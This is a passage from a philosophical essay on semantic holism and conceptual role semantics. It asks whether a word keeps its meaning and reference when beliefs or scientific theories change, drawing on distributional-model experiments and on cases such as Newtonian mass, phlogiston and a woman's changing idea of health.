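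Someone who compares meanings by distance no longer has to choose dimensions, but still has to choose a measure of similarity. Researchers now use methods of this kind to compare primate brains with much larger networks, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that these comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about how the systems work. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

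### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, measured how far the meanings in a holistic system move when something new is added to it. They used distributional models, which represent a word by the words that occur near it. The simplest kind counts how often a word occurs near each of the others. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". For "cat" the counts are 48, 4 and 2, and for "bird" they are 0, 10 and 47. Each list of counts is a position in a space. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two positions as seen from the origin. The cosine is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

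These models are holistic, because a word's position depends entirely on its relations to other words. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, in which the positions of words change, from differential instability, in which the distances between words change relative to one another. Rotating the whole space moves nearly every word but changes none of the distances. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication, because a word's meaning in such a model depends on which words are near it.

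This also gives them a reply to Fodor and Lepore about dimensions. The dimensions of a distributional model are counts or numbers produced by training, so nobody has to decide that blueness, say, is a basic property. The number of dimensions does affect the results, but researchers can test how many work best. They can also compare a word's nearest neighbours in two models even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

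In their first experiment, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but has a vocabulary of only 5,317 words. They counted the ten words on either side of each occurrence of a word. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and rebuilt the model. In the second experiment, they used Word2vec, a neural network method, to train a model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles containing about 143 million words. They then trained another model on the same articles and the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which made the collection about 15 per cent larger.

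| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| know | 1,405 | 3 | the same nine, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | nine new ones |
| can | very many | very many | the same ten, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | seven of the original ten |

Every listed similarity score for "know" changed, but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for example, went from 0.9523 to 0.9528. Adding Hemingway's story, which takes place in a café, changed the closest words to "glass" from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Part of this change is due to ambiguity, since the model doesn't distinguish glass the material from a drinking glass. The story also introduced the word "nada", which Hemingway uses 21 times. The word immediately had a measurable similarity to words that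 occur only in Stein, because the two texts share so many other words.

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's meaning is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use the word. They accept that new text may shift every word's meaning a little, and see this as an advantage because language does change. "Awful" once meant awe-inspiring, and even a word as common as "wanting" used to mean mainly "lacking". A large body of text also makes the meanings of rare words more stable, because a rare word near several common ones can't shift much once those have settled.

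### Co-occurrence and inference

The experiments answer the claim that holism must make meanings wildly unstable, because they show that a system in which every meaning depends on the others can change without falling into confusion. They are weaker evidence about conceptual roles, because words can occur near each other without being connected by inference. In both Wikipedia models, one of the closest neighbours of "can" is "must", with a similarity of about 0.89. The two words fit into the same places in sentences, but the fact that someone can do something doesn't imply that she must. The closest neighbour of "atomism" is "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation, which belongs to the same sort of discussion but which nobody infers from atomism.

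A model of this kind also can't distinguish true sentences from false ones. In *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Musil (2020) points out that if the text were full of sentences like "Cats can fly", the model would learn a poor representation of "cats". The sailor's change of mind would also hardly affect the model, because "whales are fish" and "whales are not fish" put "whales" near "fish" equally often, even though one supports an inference that the other rules out.

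Musil even argues that the version of Word2vec that Grindrod and colleagues used is atomist in how it learns, because each training step holds one word fixed and adjusts the words around it. Still, he agrees that the finished representations have meaning only through their positions relative to one another, so they are reasonable examples for a study of holism.

Another difference is that the experiments only add text. All of Stein's sentences remain after Hemingway's are added, as do all the Wikipedia articles after the philosophy is added. When a theory changes, however, people stop drawing some of their old inferences. Dalton's followers, for example, stopped calling atoms indivisible altogether, rather than just doing so less often.

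The words that moved most were rare, and new theories often introduce rare words or give uncommon words new uses. "Electron" was a new term in the 1890s, and physicists had few settled habits of using it when they began to argue about what electrons were. "Atomism" is more encouraging, since it kept seven of its ten neighbours even though its uses rose from 9 to 671. But Word2vec starts from random settings, so two models of the same text differ somewhat. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the philosophy.

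"Health" is a common word and would probably behave like "know". That would be reassuring about English, but less so about the woman, because the few inferences she changed mattered a great deal to how she lived. A measure that gives equal weight to all the contexts in which a word appears could show almost no difference between a woman who avoids fat for her health and one who doesn't.

Grindrod and colleagues consider the objection that they never say how similar meanings must be, and suggest that communication may succeed to different degrees. Suppose a host asks whether a guest likes peas, and the guest says yes. The small difference in what they meant by "peas" becomes noticeable when the host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. Alternatively, researchers could find out how similar meanings must be by observing when people complain that they have been misunderstood. Complaints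 are a sensible test for conversations, but the woman's younger self can't complain about what her older self does for the sake of "health".

### Sugar in coffee

Akeel Bilgrami hopes to keep exact sameness of meaning by limiting which beliefs count on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his distinction between a word's aggregate content, which depends on all of a person's beliefs, and its local content, which depends only on those relevant in a particular context. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but when someone offers it with coffee, the only relevant beliefs are that it is sweet and has a certain colour, texture and taste. Host and guest probably share those beliefs, so on this occasion they mean exactly the same thing by "sugar".

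Bilgrami can't rely on Block's two factors, because he wants a single kind of content. He also denies that reference is enough, even if, as Fodor would say, someone who takes Venus for two bodies has two mental words for it. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, uses Kripke's case of a man who has only one name, "Paderewski", for what he takes to be two people. Fodor would have to say that this man also has two mental words, but the reason for counting two is how the man draws inferences. Bilgrami concludes that a theory of thought needs something like conceptual roles, and with them some degree of holism.

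Bilgrami's appeal to context is least convincing when people disagree. If two people are arguing about whether sugar causes diabetes, they differ in a relevant belief, and so in the local content of "sugar". Bilgrami can stipulate that the local content includes only what both of them accept, but then it no longer explains why the one who thinks sugar causes diabetes refuses it. His appeal to context also has a problem when people agree. Suppose two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. If their shared belief fixes what "sugar" means in that context, "sugar" is a correct answer, even though people also make sugar from beets.

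Context may work better when combined with similarity. A stranger and a native of Omaha have very different beliefs about the city, but they may have much the same beliefs about how to get there from the airport. Similarly, whether the woman's relevant beliefs about health have changed depends on what she is deciding. If someone offers her a cigarette, the relevant beliefs are probably ones she has held since she was twenty, so her old resolution still applies with its old content. But if someone offers her butter, the relevant beliefs are among those she has changed. She can then say only that her old and new concepts are similar, and on Block's version of similarity that depends on whether "health" still refers to the same thing.

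## Does a word keep its reference when its theory is replaced?

On Block's two-factor theory, a woman can change her beliefs about health and still contradict her younger self, provided "health" refers to the same thing for both. In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend published arguments that threaten this reply. They argued that when scientists replace a theory, they often keep its words but give them new meanings, and Kuhn said explicitly that the words then refer to different things.

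### Kuhn and Feyerabend

Physics textbooks present Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's, because Einstein's equations turn into Newton's when everything moves slowly compared with light. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, collects the passages in which Kuhn and Feyerabend reject this account. Kuhn granted that the resulting equations look like Newton's, but argued that "mass" in them still refers to Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, whereas Newton's mass is conserved. He concluded that the equations aren't Newton's laws unless we redefine "mass".

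Kuhn made the same claim about the ordinary word "earth". In his view, the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves weren't simply mistaken, because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth", and so what they called "earth" couldn't move.

Feyerabend's main example was temperature. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, it occasionally does, though the chance is negligible for anything as large as a kettle. Because the older concept of temperature belonged to a law without exceptions, Feyerabend concluded that no concept in the kinetic theory matches it. He also argued more generally that a theory's principles help to fix the meanings of its words. On his view, a better theory usually contradicts some of those principles, so scientists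 who accept it give up both the principles and the old meanings.

This resembles the instability argument, with a theory's principles in place of a person's beliefs. Feyerabend didn't want it to cover every small change, and said that rubber bands of different strengths don't require different concepts of a rubber band. Norton replies that if words get their meanings from theories, Feyerabend isn't entitled to that exception.

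Norton thinks the dispute depends on how close together the possible referents of a word are. Suppose a bag contains coins that weigh about 5 grams each. If together they weigh 51 grams, there must be ten of them, because there can't be 10.2. Norton calls such cases "sparse", because the possible answers are far enough apart that a small error doesn't change which one is right. Mathematical functions are "dense", because every function has others as close to it as you like, and a slightly different description picks out a different one. The earth is a sparse case. Copernicus and his critics both used the word for the body they stood on, and no similar object fits what either side said about it. Norton argues that temperature is sparse too, since no other quantity determines whether two bodies will stay as they are when they touch.

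This is convincing for the earth and probably for temperature. It is less convincing for mass, because relativity has two quantities that resemble Newton's.

### Naming by pointing

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, recalls that philosophers debated the problem through the 1960s and 1970s and then forgot it without solving it. They lost interest because Kripke and Putnam had developed a causal theory of reference. According to this theory, someone introduces a word by applying it to a sample, and everyone who later picks up the word refers to the same kind of thing, whatever they believe about it. Gozzano, in *Functional Role Semantics and Reflective Equilibrium*, cites Putnam's example of ancient Greeks who looked at a river and said "this is water". Their beliefs about water differed greatly from ours, but they were referring to the same stuff.

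A word's reference depends partly on beliefs, so a change of theory may disturb it. Pointing at a sample isn't enough to give a word a reference. As Norton explains, a person who points at a cat and introduces a word for it might be naming cats, furry things or living things. She needs some idea of what kind of thing she is naming, and that idea is a belief about it. Later use can also change a word's reference without anyone deciding to change it. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Europeans misunderstood it and applied it to the island.

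### The number four

If beliefs help to fix reference, a two-factor theorist has to explain how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore ask why a word couldn't have the same role as "water" but refer to the number four. A woman with such a word would ask for "water" when thirsty and drink what she was given, but the thoughts she used the word to express would all be about a number.

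Frege would have answered that the way a person thinks of something determines what she is thinking of. A theorist who holds that a concept's role has nothing to do with its reference can't give that answer. Chalmers can give a similar one, because he uses a kind of narrow content that, together with what the world is like, determines what a word refers to. The narrow content of "water" picks out roughly whatever clear liquid fills the lakes, which is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but it could never pick out a number. But Chalmers uses conceptual roles only to explain how words get such contents, and doesn't say that the contents are roles, so his theory can't be used to defend the older kind of holism.

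Connecting role to reference also creates a problem. If a word's role helps to fix its reference, a change in the role might change the reference, and reference was supposed to be the stable part of meaning. A conceptual role theorist needs a connection tight enough to exclude the number four as a referent but loose enough for the reference to stay the same when the theory changes.

### Marks and grades

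Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that holists can have such a connection. He thinks those who appeal to two factors or to similarity concede too much by accepting that holism implies the instability thesis. Holism says a word's meaning depends on all of a person's beliefs, but it doesn't follow that every change in those beliefs changes the meaning.

His analogy is a student's grade, which depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework. Suppose exams count for 60 per cent and quizzes and homework for 20 per cent each, and a total from 80 to 89 earns a B. A student who averages 85 on exams, 80 on quizzes and 90 on homework has a total of 85. Another, who averages 80, 95 and 85, has a total of 84. Their averages differ in all three, but both get a B. If the first student's quiz average falls to 70, her total falls to 83 and she still gets a B. If it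 falls to 50, her total is 79 and she gets a C. The grade depends on the quizzes, even though a few bad ones may not change it.

Jackman calls a holist "moderate" if she thinks the function from beliefs to meanings is many-to-one, so that different beliefs can yield the same meaning, as different marks can yield the same grade. A "radical" holist thinks that different beliefs always yield different meanings. Only radical holism implies the instability thesis. Gozzano credits Peter Pagin with a similar idea, and it fits Greenberg and Harman's claim that roles may determine meanings without being identical to them.

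The function for grades is a weighted average. For words, Jackman uses a strict form of the principle of charity, taken from N. L. Wilson, on which a word refers to whatever makes the largest weighted total of the speaker's beliefs true. Suppose Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice, and Mary doesn't. Elephants still make more of each person's beliefs true than any other animals would, so both use "elephant" to refer to elephants, and they really disagree. If Mary comes to agree with Peter, she changes her mind without changing what she means by the word.

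One objection concerns a man who always calls salamanders "lizards". If his word refers to whatever makes the most of his beliefs true, it seems to refer to both lizards and salamanders, so he never makes a mistake. Jackman replies that some beliefs count for more than others. The man believes more firmly that all lizards are reptiles, and that he means the same by "lizard" as zoologists do. Both beliefs would be false if his word covered salamanders, which are amphibians.

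Weighted charity also gives the expected result for the sailor who thought that whales were fish. That belief would have been true if "whale" had referred to whale sharks, which are fish. But whale sharks don't come up to breathe, and they aren't the animals he had been watching. Far more of his important beliefs were true of whales, so he was referring to whales both before and after he learned that they aren't fish.

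On Jackman's view, even the least important beliefs contribute to a word's reference, and enough changes among them can occasionally change it, so the view isn't a form of molecularism. The question about the number four doesn't arise for him either, because a number wouldn't make anyone's beliefs about water true. Like Block, he can judge how similar two people's conceptions are by how many of their beliefs have the same truth conditions, but he takes those truth conditions to be holistic.

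The drawback of this stability is that meaning becomes mostly a matter of reference. The sky-watcher's "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" both refer to Venus, so anyone who wants to distinguish their meanings must add a finer-grained component of meaning, and that component will change as the sky-watcher's beliefs change. Jackman accepts this and leaves the problem for another occasion. His reply also doesn't help theorists who identify a word's meaning with its role.

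But in the grade analogy, a student with a total of 80.1 can lose her B because of one quiz. Similarly, if two things make a person's beliefs true to almost the same degree, one new belief might change which one her word refers to. Jackman says this will happen only rarely. He is probably right about elephants, which have no close competitors, but less obviously right about the quantities in physics.

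### Gold and platinum

Brandom looks for stability in the inferences that people ought to make. Those about gold's atomic number, for example, stay the same when people's beliefs about it change. But some correct inferences do change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the price of gold as an example. An ounce of gold cost less than an ounce of platinum in 2008 and about twice as much by 2020. If a word's meaning lies in all the inferences that preserve truth, "gold" has changed its meaning since 2008. Yet people can understand the remark "Susan loves gold" without knowing when it was made. Brandom could reply that most of the correct inferences stayed the same, so the meanings are very similar. He could also exclude prices by counting only inferences backed by laws of nature, as Sellars did with copper.

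It is harder to explain why these inferences are the correct ones. Brandom can't begin with the natural answer, that "gold" refers to gold and gold's atomic number is 79, because he wants to explain reference in terms of inference. Even someone who takes reference for granted may not be able to say which inferences are correct. The laws of relativity allow one set of inferences about rest mass and another about relativistic mass, and it isn't clear which set Newton ought to have made with "mass".

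### Mass at six-tenths of the speed of light

A body's rest mass is the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass increases with speed according to the formula M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, √(1 − v²/c²) is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms.

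Newton taught that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. In units that make the speed of light 1, a body with a rest mass of 1 and a velocity of 0.6 has a relativistic mass of 1.25, so its momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives only 0.6, a fifth too low.

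| What a Newtonian might say | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| Both of the above | false | false |
| Speeding a body up steadily from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater | true | true |
| The stone on this balance has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms | true | true |

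The last sentence fits both quantities because they are equal for a body at rest. Hartry Field, who also proposed the probabilistic definition of conceptual role, concluded in 1973 that there was no fact about which of them Newton was referring to. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the word "partially refers" to both, though Field's own term was "partial denotation". A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree, as they do in the first two rows.

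Partial denotation differs from ordinary ambiguity. Someone who says "I'm going to the bank" usually has either a river or money in mind. Newton couldn't have had one of the two masses in mind rather than the other, because he didn't know there were two.

On Field's account, many things that Newtonians said about mass were true, and Einstein's followers could accept them without translation. After Einstein, physicists could use "mass" for just one of the things it had partially denoted before, a narrowing that Field called a refinement. This account explains how Newton could have been right about so much, which is difficult to explain if "mass" simply came to refer to something else.

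John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton was referring to rest mass all along. They get some support from a passage by Einstein, translated in Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, which advises against speaking of the mass M of a moving body, because it has no clear definition, and recommends keeping to rest mass. If rest mass is the only kind of mass, Newton's formula for momentum was about rest mass and was false, though very nearly true at low speeds. But Einstein's advice was about how physicists should talk from then on. Relativistic mass is still a real quantity, a body's total energy divided by c², whatever physicists call it. So their later choice of words doesn't show what Newton was referring to.

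Norton defends a single referent differently, by pointing out that Newton's theory and Einstein's assign the moon practically the same mass. The moon moves around the earth at about one kilometre per second, and at that speed its relativistic mass and rest mass differ by only about six parts in a trillion. However, no measurement of the moon in Newton's time could have detected so small a difference, so the agreement is as good a reason to say that "mass" denoted both quantities as to say that it denoted one.

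### Priestley's air

"Phlogiston" had too few things to refer to, whereas "mass" had too many. In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected oxygen, in which a candle burned with unusual brightness. He believed that burning things give off phlogiston into the air around them, and that this gas could take up more phlogiston than ordinary air because it contained none. He therefore called it "dephlogisticated air".

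Kitcher's *Genes* (1982) presents a general account of conceptual change in science, which he had already applied to Priestley in 1978. On his account, scientists have several ways of fixing what a word refers to, and different uses of the word rely on different ones. When Priestley explained that dephlogisticated air is what remains when phlogiston leaves ordinary air, he was referring to whatever fits that description, and nothing does. When he breathed some and reported that his chest felt light and easy afterwards, he was referring to the gas he had breathed, so he said something true about oxygen. To tell such uses apart, Kitcher asks which interpretation best explains why the person said what he did.

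Kitcher lets the same expression refer on some occasions and fail to refer on others, while for Field each use of "mass" was indefinite in the same way. Kitcher's account explains why Priestley's opponent Antoine Lavoisier could learn from Priestley's experiments. But it assumes that Priestley relied on only one way of fixing the reference each time he used the expression. Priestley thought the gas in his jar and the air without phlogiston were the same thing, so he had no reason to choose between the two ways of fixing the reference, and some of his remarks may have relied on both.

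"Phlogiston" is a problem for the causal theory. Papineau objects that the theory would make the word refer to air that has lost its oxygen, since that was present when chemists thought they were dealing with phlogiston. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a theory that combines causes with descriptions can explain why such words refer to nothing. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, defends such a theory, in which a description of what something causes can remain exactly true when theories change, as long as it mentions the experimental conditions. "Whatever makes a candle flare up in the gas from this red powder" might be such a description, since it was true of oxygen in Priestley's time and still is.

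### Things that nearly fit

David Lewis returned to the idea that descriptions fix reference and found a way to derive the descriptions from a theory. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he replaces each new word in the statement of a new theory with a variable. If exactly one set of things in the world fits the resulting description, the new words refer to those things.

Papineau uses "atom" to illustrate this. Suppose that atoms are, by definition, the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, with a different kind for each element, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. It is an empirical discovery that things with these three properties exist, and it might have turned out false. The definition guarantees only that if such things exist, they are atoms. Some of the words in the definition, such as "smallest", must already have meanings, or the definition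 would fit almost anything.

This removes one source of Kuhn and Feyerabend's problem. A chemist who stops believing in phlogiston can still mean the same thing by the word, and she must if she is to deny that phlogiston exists. Papineau thinks philosophers missed this because they identified a word's meaning with the observations that lead people to apply it. When the chemist gives up the theory, she stops saying that the air around a burning candle is full of phlogiston. On the older view, this changes the meaning of her word, but on Lewis's view it changes only her beliefs.

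Taken strictly, though, the method has the same trouble with Dalton's indivisible atoms as implicit definition did, since one false claim in a theory leaves its words referring to nothing. Lewis therefore suggests that the words refer to whatever fits the theory best, if it fits closely enough. The particles that Thomson found to have parts fit Dalton's theory very closely, while nothing comes close to fitting the theory of phlogiston.

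Lewis also says that if more than one set of things fits a theory, the theory's words refer to nothing. If rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's theory equally well, this rule implies that a Newtonian who weighed a stone and reported its mass said nothing true. Field's account is more plausible here, because it makes the report true whether "mass" is read as rest mass or relativistic mass.

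Lewis left open how closely a thing must fit a theory for the theory's word to refer to it. In 1972 he suggested that most of what the theory says should be true of the thing. Papineau objects that nobody knows how to count the claims in a theory, that some claims matter more than others, and that "more than half" is too exact a standard for how people use words. He divides the claims about a thing into those that definitely belong to a word's definition, those that perhaps do, and those that definitely don't.

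For most words, the doubtful claims don't affect what the word refers to. It may or may not be part of the definition of "atom" that atoms have nuclei. But only one kind of particle satisfies the definite claims about separation and whole-number ratios, and those particles do have nuclei, so "atom" refers to them either way. A conceptual role theorist who is asked to draw a line between the beliefs that fix meaning and the ones that don't can therefore reply that there may be no exact line, but that it often doesn't matter where it would go.

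A discovery can make it matter which assumptions are part of a word's definition. Before Einstein, people assumed that the shortest path between two points is also straight in Euclid's sense, so nobody had to decide whether Euclid's axioms were part of the definition of a straight line. According to general relativity, the shortest paths in physical space don't obey those axioms. We can now say either that space contains no straight lines or that it contains some that aren't Euclidean, and the earlier use of the words gives no reason to prefer either. Papineau thinks the same could happen with "belief". If psychologists found that nothing in the brain has the internal structure that people ascribe to beliefs, it might be undecided whether there are any beliefs.

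### Caloric and electricity

When such a question arises, people settle it by deciding how to talk. Papineau compares caloric and electricity, which scientists used to believe were fluids. Caloric was supposed to flow from hot bodies to cold ones, and electricity from positively charged bodies to negatively charged ones. Neither turned out to be a fluid, yet scientists now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau finds no principle behind the difference. He suspects that scientists kept a tradition's word when they wanted to be seen as continuing the tradition, and dropped it when they wanted to break with it. Evidence still determines what heat and electricity are like, so this doesn't make physics arbitrary.

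The two cases may be less alike than Papineau thinks. Believers in caloric held that nobody could create or destroy it, but rubbing two things together produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. The total amount of electric charge is constant. So something comes closer to fitting the old theory of electricity than anything does to fitting the theory of caloric, and Lewis's test would distinguish the two cases without appealing to scientists' ambitions. Papineau's explanation works better for straight lines, where the old use doesn't help.

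Bishop and Stich (1998) distrust attempts to settle questions in the philosophy of science with a theory of reference. Inferring "there is no caloric" from "the word 'caloric' refers to nothing" requires a further premise connecting the two, which they argue philosophers usually take for granted. This is a good warning against deciding what exists by studying words, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether two people who use the same word are talking about the same thing.

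### Keeping, splitting and losing reference

Whether a word keeps its reference after a theory change depends on how many things fit its old use closely enough. If exactly one does, the word keeps its reference, and people have learned something new about the same thing. If several do and none fits clearly better than the others, the reference splits. If none do, the word never referred to anything.

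| Word | What people discovered | Things that nearly fit | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| earth | It moves | one | kept |
| atom | It has parts | one | kept |
| mass | No single quantity obeys all of Newton's laws | two | split |
| gene | Different stretches of DNA meet the usual criteria | several | split |
| phlogiston | Burning bodies take up oxygen | none | lost |
| straight line | Space isn't Euclidean | one or none | undecided |

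How a word enters the language doesn't settle whether it refers to anything. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there was a planet beyond it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the sun, which he and others called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without one. Le Verrier used the same method and had comparable evidence in both cases, but only "Neptune" referred to anything.

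Nobody could have known this in 1859, and the same is true of the other words in the table. To count the things that nearly fit a word, people need to know what things exist, which they learn from the later theory. Newton could not have known that "mass" would split. Field thought that many of our present scientific terms are probably indefinite in the same way, though we cannot say which.

"Health" might be one of these words. When the woman resolved at twenty to look after her health, she took it to include both living a long time and being strong. She usually didn't have to distinguish them, since not smoking is good for both, just as a Newtonian weighing stones didn't have to distinguish two kinds of mass. Suppose at eighty she is offered a treatment that would probably give her two more years but leave her too weak to walk. If she cared much more about one of the two at twenty, weighted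 charity may determine which of them "health" referred to. But if both fit her old use of the word equally well, she partly resolved to pursue each, and what she meant at twenty doesn't determine whether she should accept the treatment.

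## When does a change of meaning amount to a change of values?

A woman refused butter at twenty for her health, and at fifty she eats it without guilt. According to one argument from conceptual role semantics, her values have changed as well as her diet.

1. To value something is to have an attitude, such as wanting it, to a content.
2. The roles of a person's concepts fix the contents of her values.
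3. When she accepts a new theory, the roles of some of these concepts change.
4. So the contents of some of her values change.
5. Values with different contents are different values.
6. So when she accepts a new theory, she exchanges some of her values for different ones.

The first step's division between attitude and content is standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can hold different attitudes to the same content, or the same attitude to different contents. One farmer hopes for rain while another fears it, and a third hopes for sun. But the argument works only if "content" means different things at different steps.

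| Step | What "content" has to be |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Valuing is an attitude to a content | anything an attitude can have as its object |
| 2. Roles fix contents | something that depends on how the person thinks, such as narrow content |
| 4. New roles bring new contents | something so fine-grained that any new role changes it |
| 5. New contents bring new values | whatever determines what would satisfy the value |

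The third step isn't about content, but it fails for ordinary learning if roles consist of dispositions to respond to evidence.

Suppose a thirsty man learns on his way to the tap that water is H₂O. The role of his concept of water has changed, and perhaps its narrow content has too, but the same glass of water will still satisfy him. Block can therefore say that the fifth step depends on a different kind of content from the kind that changed. Jackman can reject the fourth step, because he thinks different roles can yield the same meaning. A theorist who identifies content with the whole role, and recognises no other kind, can't give either reply, so she has to say that the man has a different desire when he reaches the tap from the one he had when he set out.

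That is hard to believe. The argument is much more convincing when a new role also changes what would satisfy the value, and we have to examine a case closely to tell whether it has.

### Three reasons to eat butter

The woman might have started eating butter because she learned that it does less harm than she thought. In that case, only her beliefs about how to stay healthy have changed. If she now counts different things as health, the content of her value has changed. If she cares less about health than she used to, perhaps because she has taken up cooking, her attitude has changed.

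Someone who used to refuse butter for the sake of her health might start eating it because her beliefs about butter have changed, because she cares less about health, or because she now means something different by "health". Her behavior at breakfast would be the same in each case, but new evidence could separate them. Suppose a good study shows that butter shortens lives after all. If only her beliefs had changed, she will go back to refusing it. If she cares less about health, she will agree that butter is bad for her and eat it anyway. If she has stopped counting a long life as part of health, she may accept the study but deny that it has anything to do with her health.

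The line between means and values is less clear than this suggests. At twenty she avoided fat in order to be thin, but she may never have asked herself whether being thin was a means to health or part of what she meant by "health". If we can't separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from the other inferences we draw with it, we also can't separate beliefs about means from the content of a value.

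A conceptual role theorist also has trouble separating content from attitude, because a concept's role includes its effect on decisions. When the woman stops caring about health, she stops making decisions for its sake, and the role of "health" changes. If every such effect counts, a smoker who doesn't care about his health can't have the same concept of it as his doctor. The theorist could leave the strength of a person's desires out of the role, but would need a reason to exclude that part and keep the others.

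### Preferences over propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a theory of preference that makes some of these distinctions exact. He treated preferences as attitudes to propositions, the things that sentences express and that people believe or doubt. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might come true, weighted by how probable each would be if it did. If the ways are possible worlds, complete ways things might be, the formula is

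V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w),

where V(A) is the desirability of the proposition A, V(w) is the desirability of a world w, and the sum covers all the worlds.

Suppose the woman gives a desirability of 10 to every world in which she is strong and active at eighty, and 0 to every other. At twenty she thinks she has a 0.7 chance of this if she avoids fat and a 0.4 chance if she doesn't, so avoiding fat has a desirability of 7 and eating it has a desirability of 4. At fifty she puts the chances at 0.5 and 0.6, so the desirabilities are 5 and 6. She now prefers eating fat, although every world is as desirable to her as before. If she had come to care less about her old age, the 10 would have fallen.

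Many philosophers take a proposition to be the set of worlds in which it is true. A proposition then can't change its content, because a set can't gain or lose members, but a sentence can come to express a different set. Suppose a person's sentence "I am healthy" used to express the set of worlds in which she lives a long time, and now expresses the set in which she is strong. If she attaches her desirabilities to the worlds themselves, she will pursue the same life as before and only describe it differently. But suppose she attaches her value to the sentence, and resolves every January to be healthy. Then she will come to value the worlds in which she is strong. In Jeffrey's terms, a change in what a word means has changed the desirabilities of the worlds.

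A theory that treats propositions as sets of possible worlds can't describe some preferences. A cook may want salt in the soup and be horrified at the thought of sodium chloride in it. Since salt is sodium chloride, no possible world contains one without the other, so the theory gives both propositions the same desirability.

People also think in rough possibilities rather than complete worlds, and a discovery may divide one of these possibilities. Learning of the treatment that would give the woman a longer but feebler old age divides "I am healthy" in this way. Suppose "I am healthy" had a desirability of 10 before she made the distinction. If she thinks the two kinds of old age equally likely, Jeffrey's formula requires their desirabilities to average 10. Her old preferences are consistent with 10 and 10, 4 and 16, or 20 and 0, so they don't settle whether she should accept the treatment.

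If roles distinguish propositions, the cook is no longer a problem, because "salt" and "sodium chloride" have different roles for him. But the account of the woman's change of mind may then fail, because it compares the desirability of eating fat before and after she read about it, and conditionalization compares her old and new credences in one proposition. If reading replaces every proposition with a new one, neither comparison is possible. Defining roles by responses to evidence would avoid this problem.

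### The biggest fish in the sea

Suppose that before the sailor read any zoology, he gave money each year to protect the biggest fish in the sea, by which he meant whales. Then he learns that whales aren't fish and that the biggest fish is the whale shark. He may keep giving to whales, because he cares about those animals whatever they are, or he may switch to whale sharks, because he cares about whatever is the biggest fish. Philosophers call the first desire *de re*, about the thing, and the second *de dicto*, about whatever fits the description.

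If the sailor cares about the thing itself, he goes on valuing it and gives up a description of it, but if he cares about the description, he keeps the description and values a different thing. In either case he can truthfully say that he has kept his value. Before he read the book, the same donation satisfied either desire, so he may have had no reason to find out which he had.

A change in the meaning of the word "fish" affects only the sailor's desire for whatever fits the description. A desire about whales themselves depends on whether the sailor's thought still refers to whales, and that reference is usually more stable than the word's meaning.

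### When the heart outlived the brain

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart, breathing and brain all stopped within minutes of one another, whichever failed first, so nobody had to decide which of them life depended on. In the 1950s, ventilators began moving air through the lungs of patients whose brains had been destroyed, and their hearts could go on beating as long as they got oxygen. In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients in this condition. They called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, rather than death.

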